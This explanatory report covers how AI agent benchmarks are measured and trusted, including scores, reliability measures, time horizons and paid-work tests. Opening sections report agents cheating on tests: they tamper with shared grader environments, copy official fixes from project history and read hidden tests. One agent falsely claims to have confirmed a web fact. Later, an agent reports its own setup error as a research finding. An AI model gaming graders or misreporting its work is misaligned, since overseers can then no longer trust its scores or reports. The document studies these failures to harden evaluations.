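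Many of the most serious flaws let an agent change something that the grader relies on, often because the two share a computer. Others let the agent get the expected answers. After three rounds of repairs, BenchJack found no more exploits in OSWorld or WebArena. On Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, a round of repairs blocked the first exploit, but BenchJack soon found others. Wang and colleagues argue that some of these designs need rebuilding because no patch can properly separate the agent from the grader.

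BenchJack shows how well a tool can cheat after studying the grader, but an agent in an ordinary test knows much less. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models that were given only the task descriptions from five command-line benchmarks. The models could pass 323 of the 1,968 tasks (16%) by cheating.

### How often agents really take shortcuts

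*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) examined 3,810 passing attempts to find out what agents do in ordinary tests. One AI judge classified each attempt, and a second tried to refute the first. Two people also labeled 39 of the attempts. They agreed with each other on 31, and the AI verdicts matched theirs on all 31.

The table shows the share of passed tasks on which at least one attempt deliberately took a forbidden shortcut. SWE-bench Pro is a harder test of work on real software projects.

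| Model | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 0% |

The main problem on SWE-bench Pro was that agents copied the official fix from the project's stored history. Fable 5.1 and Astra did this far less often than their predecessors. They may be less prone to copying, or their tests may have given them less access to the answers. Luo and colleagues didn't standardize the test settings, so they can't tell which.

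Some attempts passed when they should have failed, though they showed no clear sign of cheating. One agent claimed to have confirmed an artwork's position in an online list, but the page had returned only its introduction. The grader accepted the answer.

Two other groups found agents looking up answers. Jain, of the programming-tools company Cursor, reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts at SWE-bench Pro. The model's score fell sharply once Jain's team blocked the project history and restricted internet access. Liu and Han discarded their early harness tests because DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access had downloaded the published fix in 71% of attempts.

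Looking up a fix can be reasonable, since a programmer who finds one online saves their employer time. But a high score achieved this way is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

Models can also learn benchmark answers during training, a problem called contamination. This may partly explain why some models can answer BrowseComp questions without web access. Benchmark developers often add a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets AI companies find test material and remove it from their training data. This works only if the companies look for the string, and it doesn't catch copies without it.

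### How Terminal-Bench 3.0 guards against cheating

Terminal-Bench now runs the agent and the grader in separate containers. When an attempt ends, the harness copies the agent's output files into a second container, where the tests run. An agent that tampers with its own container therefore can't affect the tests. Saving the files also lets the team regrade old attempts after it corrects a test.

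Separate containers can't stop an agent from submitting a bad file that passes weak tests, so the team has experts compare the instructions with the tests and has an agent try to cheat on each task before release. Snorkel AI describes two simpler checks. The reference solution must receive full marks, and an agent that does nothing must receive zero. The second check would have exposed the τ-bench problem.

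The Terminal-Bench team still gives agents full internet access because it believes they show their abilities best with all their tools. It instructs them not to look for solutions or hints, which it calls "surprisingly effective". It also announced that, for its public leaderboard, an AI judge would read every passing attempt and developers could dispute the judge's findings.

Repairs also need checking. In one case that Luo and colleagues studied, a repair blocked access to a project's history but left a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere. Replaying the original shortcut suggested the problem was solved, but in one of seven new attempts the agent read the copy.

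### When two scores come from different tests

Even with perfect graders, two scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. The best-studied reason is that they may come from different harnesses. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that, across many benchmarks, the range between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses, but the harness can still have a large effect on a particular benchmark. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another on a small set of programming tasks.

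*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how well different harnesses agree on the ranking of models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing research results, but only 0.15 on the web tasks of Online-Mind2Web. The Online-Mind2Web figure is very uncertain and could plausibly be as high as 0.58, but even then a different harness could easily change the ranking.

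Part of the harness effect comes from speed. Buchanan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Codex than in Terminus 2, but most of the gap disappeared when they multiplied the time limit by 32. For GPT-5.4 mini, the extra time cut the gap from 30 points to 5. Such a gap may matter less to someone who can leave an agent running overnight than to someone who needs an answer within the hour.

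Step limits matter for the same reason. OpenAI's o3 scored between 9.1% and 23.0% on OSWorld-Verified, depending on how many steps XLANG Lab allowed. Reasoning settings can change scores too, as they did for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on OSWorld 2.0. Because of such effects, Terminal-Bench has to enforce its limits. *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes how the Terminal-Bench team asked the developer of an agent called OB-1 to resubmit its results with the correct time limits. The developer did so, and OB-1 returned to first place.

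Developers may also run the whole benchmark several times and report the highest score. With three runs, the gain is usually small. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that scores from identical runs had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the best of three runs would be about 1.3 points above the average.

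The gain is much larger if a task counts as solved whenever any one of several attempts succeeds:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and *k* is the number of attempts. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task would score 87.5% with three independent attempts. That score is useful if the user can easily tell which attempt succeeded, and misleading otherwise.

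Some developers even change the tasks, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in different ways for OSWorld 2.0.

### How much of a gap could be luck?

Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks. A different set of 100 similar tasks would probably give a slightly different score. A confidence interval shows how different it might be:

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

95% confidence interval = *p* ± 1.96 × standard error

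If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, the standard error of its score is 4.9 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many tasks.

The formula works badly for scores near 0% or 100%. An agent that completed all 100 tasks would get an interval with no width, as if it could never fail. A simple correction is to add two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures before applying the formula. For 95 successes in 100 tasks, this means using 97 out of 104, which gives an interval from about 88% to 98%.

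If two agents score 60% and 70% on separate sets of 100 tasks, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 points, so the 10-point lead could be luck. If both agents attempted the same tasks, comparing them task by task is more informative. Suppose their results differed on 18 tasks, and the leader succeeded on 14 of those. If the agents were equally good, each of the 18 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least that uneven would happen only about 3% of the time. If their results differed on 60 tasks and the leader succeeded on 35 of those, the lead would still be 10 points, but a split at least that uneven would happen about 25% of the time.

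Small benchmarks also miss real differences. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a gap of a dozen points between two harnesses only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a gap of about 5 points four times in five.

Published margins can be narrower than this. Terminal-Bench lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4%, plus or minus 2.2 points, on version 2.1, while the formula gives a margin of almost 8 points for 89 tasks. The leaderboard runs each task five times, which reduces the effect of luck in individual attempts but doesn't show how the agent would do on 89 other tasks. Margins like these also don't account for a faulty grader, which would make the same mistakes however many times the agent ran.

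### What to check before comparing two scores

- Both scores should use the same measure and version of the benchmark. With Terminal-Bench, old scores still stand only if the first two parts of the version number haven't changed.
- The harness, time and step limits, reasoning setting and number of attempts should match. The safest comparison is between results from one independent tester, because developers tend to choose the settings that suit their own agent.
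- Someone should have looked for answers within the agent's reach and read a sample of the passing attempts. A sudden jump on a benchmark with public solutions deserves particular suspicion.
- A sample of the failures needs the same attention, especially if every agent fails the same task.
- The gap should be larger than chance would explain, preferably in a task-by-task comparison.

If those details are missing, a gap of less than about 10 points on a 100-task benchmark is best treated as a tie.

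## How dependable is an agent that usually succeeds?

Even with an accurate benchmark score, a user can't always predict whether an agent's next attempt will succeed. An agent that scores 80% might fail at the same fifth of its tasks every time, or it might fail at any task one time in five. The best public models now succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, but few people would trust an agent with important work at that success rate. The tasks that agents complete four times in five are much shorter. Tests of models released up to mid-2026 also found that agents' accuracy had improved much faster than their consistency.

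### Two agents that average 80%

Suppose a company tests two agents on the same tasks. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of success on every task. The selective agent always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. They have the same success rate, but two other measures tell them apart:

- pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* independent attempts at the same task.
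- pass@k is the chance that it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts.

If *p* is the agent's chance of success on a particular task, then

pass^k = average over all tasks of *p*^*k*

| Agent | Success rate | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 80% | 17% | Over 99.9% |
| Selective | 80% | 80% | 80% |

These are the two extremes. Any other agent with an 80% success rate has a pass^8 somewhere between 17% and 80%.

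The selective agent is easier to deploy. After a trial, the company can give it the kinds of task it handles well and keep the rest for its staff. Any of the erratic agent's results could be bad, so someone has to check them all. The selective agent loses this advantage if nobody can recognize the hard tasks in advance. It's easy to see that a refund is in a foreign currency, but harder to tell beforehand that a customer has two accounts.

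The erratic agent is more useful when its work is easy to check and a failed attempt does no harm. A programmer with a good set of tests can run it again whenever the code fails, and two tries will produce working code 96% of the time. A bank can't rely on retries for transfers, because a wrong transfer can do harm.

Real agents fall between these extremes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its success rate was 50% and its pass^8 was about 33%. An erratic agent with the same success rate would have a pass^8 of 0.4%, so GPT-5 was much closer to the selective type.

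### Customer service with a rulebook

Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with *τ-bench*, the test of simulated customer service. An AI model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop. The agent uses tool calls to look up and change the company's records, and it must follow a written policy. If a customer wants to cancel a flight, for example, the agent has to confirm the customer's identity, check whether the fare allows a refund, and either refund the right amount or refuse. The grader compares the final records with the correct ones.

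Consistency matters in this kind of work because two customers with the same problem should get the same answer. The customer's wording changes between attempts, so repeating a task shows whether the agent applies the policy however the request is worded. The first results were poor. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single try, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was below 25%.

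In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite an audit that found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. When they dropped those tasks, the agents' success rates rose considerably, but the agents didn't reliably become more consistent, so the faulty tasks don't fully explain the inconsistency.

The benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, adds telephone support, where the customer also has to act, for example by changing a phone setting, while the agent gives instructions. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 completed 98.7% of these tasks. At that success rate, pass^8 would be 90% if every task were equally likely to fail, and higher if the failures were concentrated in a few tasks. The telephone tasks were therefore close to saturated a year ago, and they aren't much help in identifying the most dependable current model.

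### Do small mistakes add up?

Long jobs look almost hopeless on paper. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of getting through 300 steps without a mistake is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

This number of steps is realistic. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per desktop job.

The calculation assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake and that its mistakes are independent. If the agent instead repairs half of its mistakes, its chance of finishing the job correctly rises from 5% to 22%. If it repairs nine in ten, the chance is 74%, the same as for an agent that repairs nothing but gets 99.9% of steps right.

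How well agents recover seems to depend on whether they can see that something went wrong. Rabanser and colleagues simulated tool failures, such as timeouts and rejected logins, with a 20% probability. Most models did nearly as well as when the tools worked. GPT-6 Astra also corrected many of its own errors on simulated robots, where a camera image can show that an object has fallen. But the desktop agents in OSWorld 2.0 put little effort into finding and repairing mistakes, which can be harder to notice than a timeout. For example, a wrong daily allowance on an expense form looks just like a right one and produces no error message.

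The second assumption doesn't hold either. Among tasks of similar length, GPT-5 always completed some and never completed others. If its mistakes had been independent, its odds of success would have been similar on all of them. Many failures must therefore come from something about the task, such as a skill the agent lacks or an instruction it misreads every time. These failures happen however short the task is, and trying again doesn't help.

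Longer jobs are still harder. In OSWorld 2.0, agents completed almost none of the longest jobs, even though their partial scores stayed high. A few uncorrected mistakes per job would produce this pattern. Multiplying together the chances of success at each step overstates how much harder long jobs are, but it correctly predicts that an agent can do most of a long job well and rarely get all of it right.

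### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, where a task's length is the time a skilled human takes to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and computer security.

METR first pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. (For some tasks it has to rely on an expert's estimate.) The agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious attempts for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which has this form:

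chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *H* is the 50% horizon, and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance of success is one half.

For example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, quotes METR's August 2025 results for GPT-5, which put its success rate at 50% on tasks of 2 hours and 17 minutes and 80% on tasks of 25 minutes. A curve through those two points has a *b* of about 0.8. It gives GPT-5 an 89% chance of completing a 10-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

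In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold per year. METR needed the new tasks because its previous set couldn't give reliable results above 16 hours, so the 27-hour figure isn't strictly comparable with earlier ones.

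### How much shorter is the horizon at 80%?

GPT-5's horizon was about five and a half times as long at 50% success as at 80%. The first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%, a ratio of almost 14. METR corrected a mistake in its fitting the following month, and the 50% estimate fell to about 12 hours.

These ratios are another reason to doubt that mistakes simply accumulate. If an agent ran the same risk of failure in every minute's worth of work, its 50% horizon would always be about 3.1 times as long as its 80% horizon. GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, would then have succeeded on 88% of 25-minute tasks and 9% of eight-hour ones. It actually succeeded less often than this predicts on short tasks and more often on long ones. This fits the evidence that agents fail some tasks regardless of their length.

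The growing ratio doesn't prove that agents have become less dependable. METR (2026) explains that the curve has only two parameters, so the 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement. When a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve flattens, which can lower the 80% horizon even if the model does as well as before on short tasks.

Many jobs need a success rate far above 80%. METR notes that some tasks aren't worth automating below about 98%, especially if errors are serious and hard to detect. But it can't estimate a 99% horizon with its current tasks. It would need around 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, and almost none of them could be faulty. If 2% were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

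Horizons may also be much shorter in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own researchers' use of AI. By Naam's figures, the horizons at 80% success work out to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam calculates that METR's method would give the same models horizons 33 and 41 times as long.

That comparison has two weaknesses. METR didn't measure the METR-style horizons; Naam inferred them from the models' scores on a general index of AI capability. Some real tasks may also be impossible, as Naam discusses. If 15% of the tasks that researchers hand over can't be done as requested, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. A small share of impossible tasks could therefore make the 80% horizon far shorter, even if the agent were no worse. Even so, METR's tasks are unusually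 tidy, and it would be surprising if horizons were as long in ordinary work.

### What a time horizon doesn't mean

A model's 27-hour horizon describes how long a task takes a person. It is most commonly misread as how long the model can work alone. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon is also based on the time needed by someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An employee who already knows the code would need less time, perhaps much less than two hours for a "two-hour" task.

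A model's time horizon on software tasks is a poor predictor of its horizon on other work. METR found that horizons for tasks that involve looking at a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models had trouble seeing what was on the screen. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Models have since become much better at reading screens and controlling robots, so both gaps have probably changed.

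The estimates are rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model completed most of the tasks, leaving few that could show its limits.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, which was the main reason that GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and the horizon of one early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, only 5 had times from people who had completed them, and the other times were estimates.

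In November, an outside analyst tested how much errors in the human times could change METR's horizons (ErnestScribbler, 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*). A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a 10-hour horizon could really be about 4 hours or 23 hours. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

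The growth rate was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That makes sense, because an error that makes every horizon twice as long doesn't change the doubling time. The main risk is an error that grows with task length. For example, METR might have given the hardest tasks to its best people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data. The doubling time also depends on the period studied. With the larger set of tasks, METR found that it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

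Doubling a horizon also takes more improvement from some starting points than from others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was in the range where difficulty barely changes with task length, so a small change in ability can change the estimate a lot.

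### Has reliability risen with accuracy?

A time horizon combines all failures into one curve. Rabanser and colleagues instead borrowed four questions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers need to know how a system fails as well as how often. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 26 valid airline tasks from τ-bench and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a general assistance test that requires browsing the web and working with files.

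| Quality | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five identical runs of each task | Low for all models, with no dependable improvement |
| Robustness | Failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Good with failures and formats, mixed with rewording |
| Predictability | Agents rated their confidence after each task | More realistic confidence, but often little help in spotting failures |
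| Safety | A model judge looked for broken rules and rated the harm | Fewer broken rules in the newest models |

Reliability rose, but much less than accuracy. The overall score, which averages the first three qualities, improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that customer service is more structured, which may make it easier for agents to behave consistently. They leave safety out of the average because a rare disaster would hardly change the average.

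Some of the weak progress on consistency may come from the formula:

consistency = average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

The selective agent from the earlier example scores 1 for consistency and the erratic agent scores 0.36. But an agent that fails every task also scores 1. If that agent improves until it succeeds half the time on each task, its score falls to 0, although any user would prefer the improved version. A flat consistency score while agents improve rapidly is therefore less worrying than it sounds. This also helps explain why small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, though Rabanser and colleagues give another reason, that large models know more ways to approach a task.

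Oddly, models that coped with broken tools in robustness tests could still fail when a customer wrote "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". A company can fix its tools but can't control how its customers write, so sensitivity to wording may matter more in practice than trouble with broken tools.

Confidence ratings are useful only if they differ between good and bad results. Suppose the erratic agent reports 80% confidence after every task. Its ratings are calibrated, because it succeeds 80% of the time, but they don't help a supervisor decide which results to check. Recent models, especially Claude, are better calibrated than older ones. They are also better at telling their successes from their failures on the customer-service tasks, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

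The most common safety violations were wrong charges and refunds. Most violations were minor, and each developer's strongest model broke the fewest rules.

The study used only one harness per benchmark, and its 26 customer-service tasks are few enough for chance to affect the results. The newest models it tested include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so it can't show whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 is more consistent. It shows that two years of rising scores didn't automatically produce dependable agents. Rabanser and colleagues argue that how much unreliability matters depends on who checks the work. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can still be a good assistant to a programmer who reviews its code, but it would be a bad replacement for a customer-service department.

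## How much paid work can agents complete without help?

A company that wants an agent to take over a customer-service job needs to know both how often the agent fails and whether it can do the whole job, including the parts nobody wrote down. Agents still do badly on most tests of whether they can do whole jobs. In July 2026, the best agent tested on real freelance projects matched a professional's work on about one project in six. In November, Epoch AI gave six models work that its own staff do, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

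Results also vary widely between tests. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 16.4% on one test of professional work and 69.6% on another, so no single score shows how much paid work agents can do.

### From a task to a job

Someone who writes a benchmark task does part of the work in advance by deciding what needs doing, collecting the files and describing the result. In paid work, much less of this is often done beforehand. Suppose an editor asks a new researcher for "something on data centers for Thursday's newsletter". The researcher has to pick a question, find the figures in a shared folder, notice that last year's spreadsheet used a different definition, and work out the house style mainly from past examples. The editor, rather than a test script, then decides whether to publish the piece or send it back.

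Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three tests built from paid work, including GDPval. They expected agents with higher scores to be more useful in practice, but found that the tasks were well defined and fairly self-contained. An agent could do very well on these tests and still be unable to do all the work of any profession.

### Eleven tasks from one workplace

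The Epoch Automation Reports, which test agents on Epoch AI's own work, come closer to a real job. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

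In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch graded the work with a rubric listing what it expects from an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to an agent.

At 65%, Epoch would have rejected every one of these results or sent it back for revision. One task called for a pilot experiment, a small trial run of a research idea. Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Good writing and tidy code elsewhere in the report couldn't have made up for this error, and a manager who read only the write-up might have believed the finding.

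Agents may have met the easier items first, so 65% doesn't mean they are two-thirds of the way to doing the work alone. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. They were better at coding and data analysis than at work that depends on judgment or on picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a chart crammed with information, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

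Fable 5.1 did reach the required standard on one task, making a basic chart. It can usually produce an acceptable one on the first try, so Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the test, and Epoch now partly automates the step in its daily work. Dropping tasks that agents have mastered keeps a test useful but also lowers the average score, so the 65% doesn't show what share of Epoch's work agents can do.

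The November round tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard. The test is harsher than a job in one way, because a new designer who handed in the crowded chart would be told what was wrong with it and get another chance.

### Freelance projects a client would accept

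The Remote Labor Index covers far more kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects that clients had commissioned, such as product designs, animations, floor plans and web apps. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the projects came from 358 verified freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total. According to Scale AI, the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and paid $200.

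People compare each agent's work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the July 2026 results:

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |

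The previous record was 4.2%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the rise since then probably comes from a better setup. The newer agents had a desktop with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent also acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision, because agents tend to overrate their own work. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both ran in Claude Code, so the gap between them is better evidence of progress in the models.

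The rejected work often looks good at first glance. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the three-dimensional model that the picture was supposed to show was a crude, misshapen block. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring was much better than earlier agents' attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone weren't up to professional standard.

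Fable 5 wasn't necessarily cheap, either. It could spend up to $150 per project, and if it had done so every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, compared with the $600 that clients paid on average. The actual cost was lower if many projects used less than the limit, but a client would still have to pick out the 38 good results from all 240.

Agents succeeded on projects that take a professional a long time as often as on short ones, or slightly more often. The time horizons that METR measures on software tasks are therefore little help to a freelancer in predicting which projects are at risk. Agents can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't yet transcribe music well, which a skilled person can do quickly.

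Newer models may do much better, at least in design. Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026) uses briefs from Contra's freelance marketplace and asks people to choose between two designs without knowing who made them. Human designs won 74% of their comparisons and Fable 5.2's won 73%. Most of those wins came against other entries, but the benchmark's ratings imply that people would prefer the human design to Fable 5.2's about 54% of the time. A system called Gestalt, whose developer hasn't been named, ranked above both.

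These votes are hard to reconcile with an automation rate of 15.8%, even allowing for the newer model. This may be partly because choosing the more attractive of two designs is easier than deciding whether a client could use the files. GPT-5.5's bathroom picture, for example, might have won a vote.

### Why one model has two scores on Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark led by a group at the University of California, Berkeley, turns projects that experts have completed into tasks whose results a program grades. An agent might calculate legal fees from a billing register or lay out a circuit board, and it can click, type, browse or write code to do so. The full collection has more than 1,500 tasks, each of which would take a person hours to weeks, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026).

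Claude Fable 5 has two very different published results on this benchmark, about 22% in June and 48.7% in September. The gap most likely comes from different scoring methods rather than a large improvement in the model. The September figure is from an OpenAI table that lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 53.6%. Berkeley RDI reports 53.6 as Sol's average score and 30.6% as its full-pass rate. The scores in OpenAI's table therefore include partial credit, while the June figure most likely counts only full passes.

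The current version, 1.1, has 122 public tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists both measures as of November:

| Model | Strict score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 48.4% |

Only four tasks separate the top four models, so their order could be luck. Sol's partial score is 5 points lower than on the earlier, 152-task version, though its strict score is almost the same. Google DeepMind has reported 75.8% for one of its models. LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam* identifies this as an average score, measured with a five-hour limit, so it doesn't mean that the model completed three-quarters of the tasks.

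Progress has been faster on AutomationBench, which tests agents on business workflows that need several steps and tools. In September OpenAI reported 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 31.4% for Fable 5.1 and 26.9% for Claude Opus 5. The older GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 scored 18.1% and 17.4%. LLM Stats' *AutomationBench* gives the same figure for Fable 5, so there is no sign that the two sources use different measures. The best score more than doubled between June and September, but Astra still failed most of the workflows.

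A test's difficulty depends on who chose the tasks and why. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, designed GDPx around fields where it expects the strongest models to be most valuable, such as chip design, law and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that Agents' Last Exam is wrong to choose its fields from a government list of occupations, because AI's effects are so uneven. On GDPx's 206 tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. Those scores count refusals in biology and computer security as failures.

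In December, Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the nine-hour workdays in ORGWorld, a simulated organization where responsibilities change and the agent has to follow company rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon came second with 55.4%, and that 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. The result suggests that the best agent can often handle a long day of changing duties, although simulated colleagues and records are tidier than real ones.

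### What AI companies see in their own work

AI companies can measure agents on work that their own employees delegate. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, compared with 23% in March. Success was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

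Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and presumably do the ones that look hopeless for an agent themselves. So the 46% probably overstates the share of all such research work that agents could do. Choosing tasks this way can also hide progress, because people give agents harder tasks as the agents improve.

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer the agent or contribute. Steering could mean anything from a one-line correction to an afternoon of discussion, so the figure doesn't show how much time people spent.

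Agents did much worse when they had to supply the main idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement that the human researchers' method produced. This early version of the test uses only one paper, so it can't show how agents would do across research in general.

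### What checking costs

An agent that often fails can still save time, depending on how long its work takes to check and repair. If a person would need *T* hours to do a job alone, then on average

time saved = *T* − *c* − (1 − *p*) × *r*

Here *c* is the time it takes to instruct the agent and check the result, *p* is the chance that the result is acceptable, and *r* is the time needed to fix or redo a bad one. These are some hypothetical cases for a three-hour job:

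| Chance of acceptable work | Instructing and checking | Repairing bad work | Average time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 53 minutes |
| 46% | 90 minutes | 3 hours | None (7 minutes lost) |
| 16% | 30 minutes | 3 hours | None (1 minute lost) |
| 16% | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour 40 minutes |

If a person has to redo every bad result from scratch, the agent saves time only when *p* is greater than *c*/*T*. If checking takes half as long as the job, the agent has to succeed more than half the time. The last row shows why work that an employer would reject can still be useful. If a draft has a few obvious faults, a person may need an hour to fix them but doesn't have to do the rest of the job.

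The formula optimistically assumes that the checker finds every mistake. Catching the flaw in Astra's pilot experiment required looking at why the runs had failed, and catching the fake bathroom picture required opening the three-dimensional model.

Another AI model can't yet be relied on for this. The Center for AI Safety built a model judge that opened the files in real programs, and adjusted it until its overall automation rate for four older models matched the human one. On newer models it was far too generous:

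| Agent's model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

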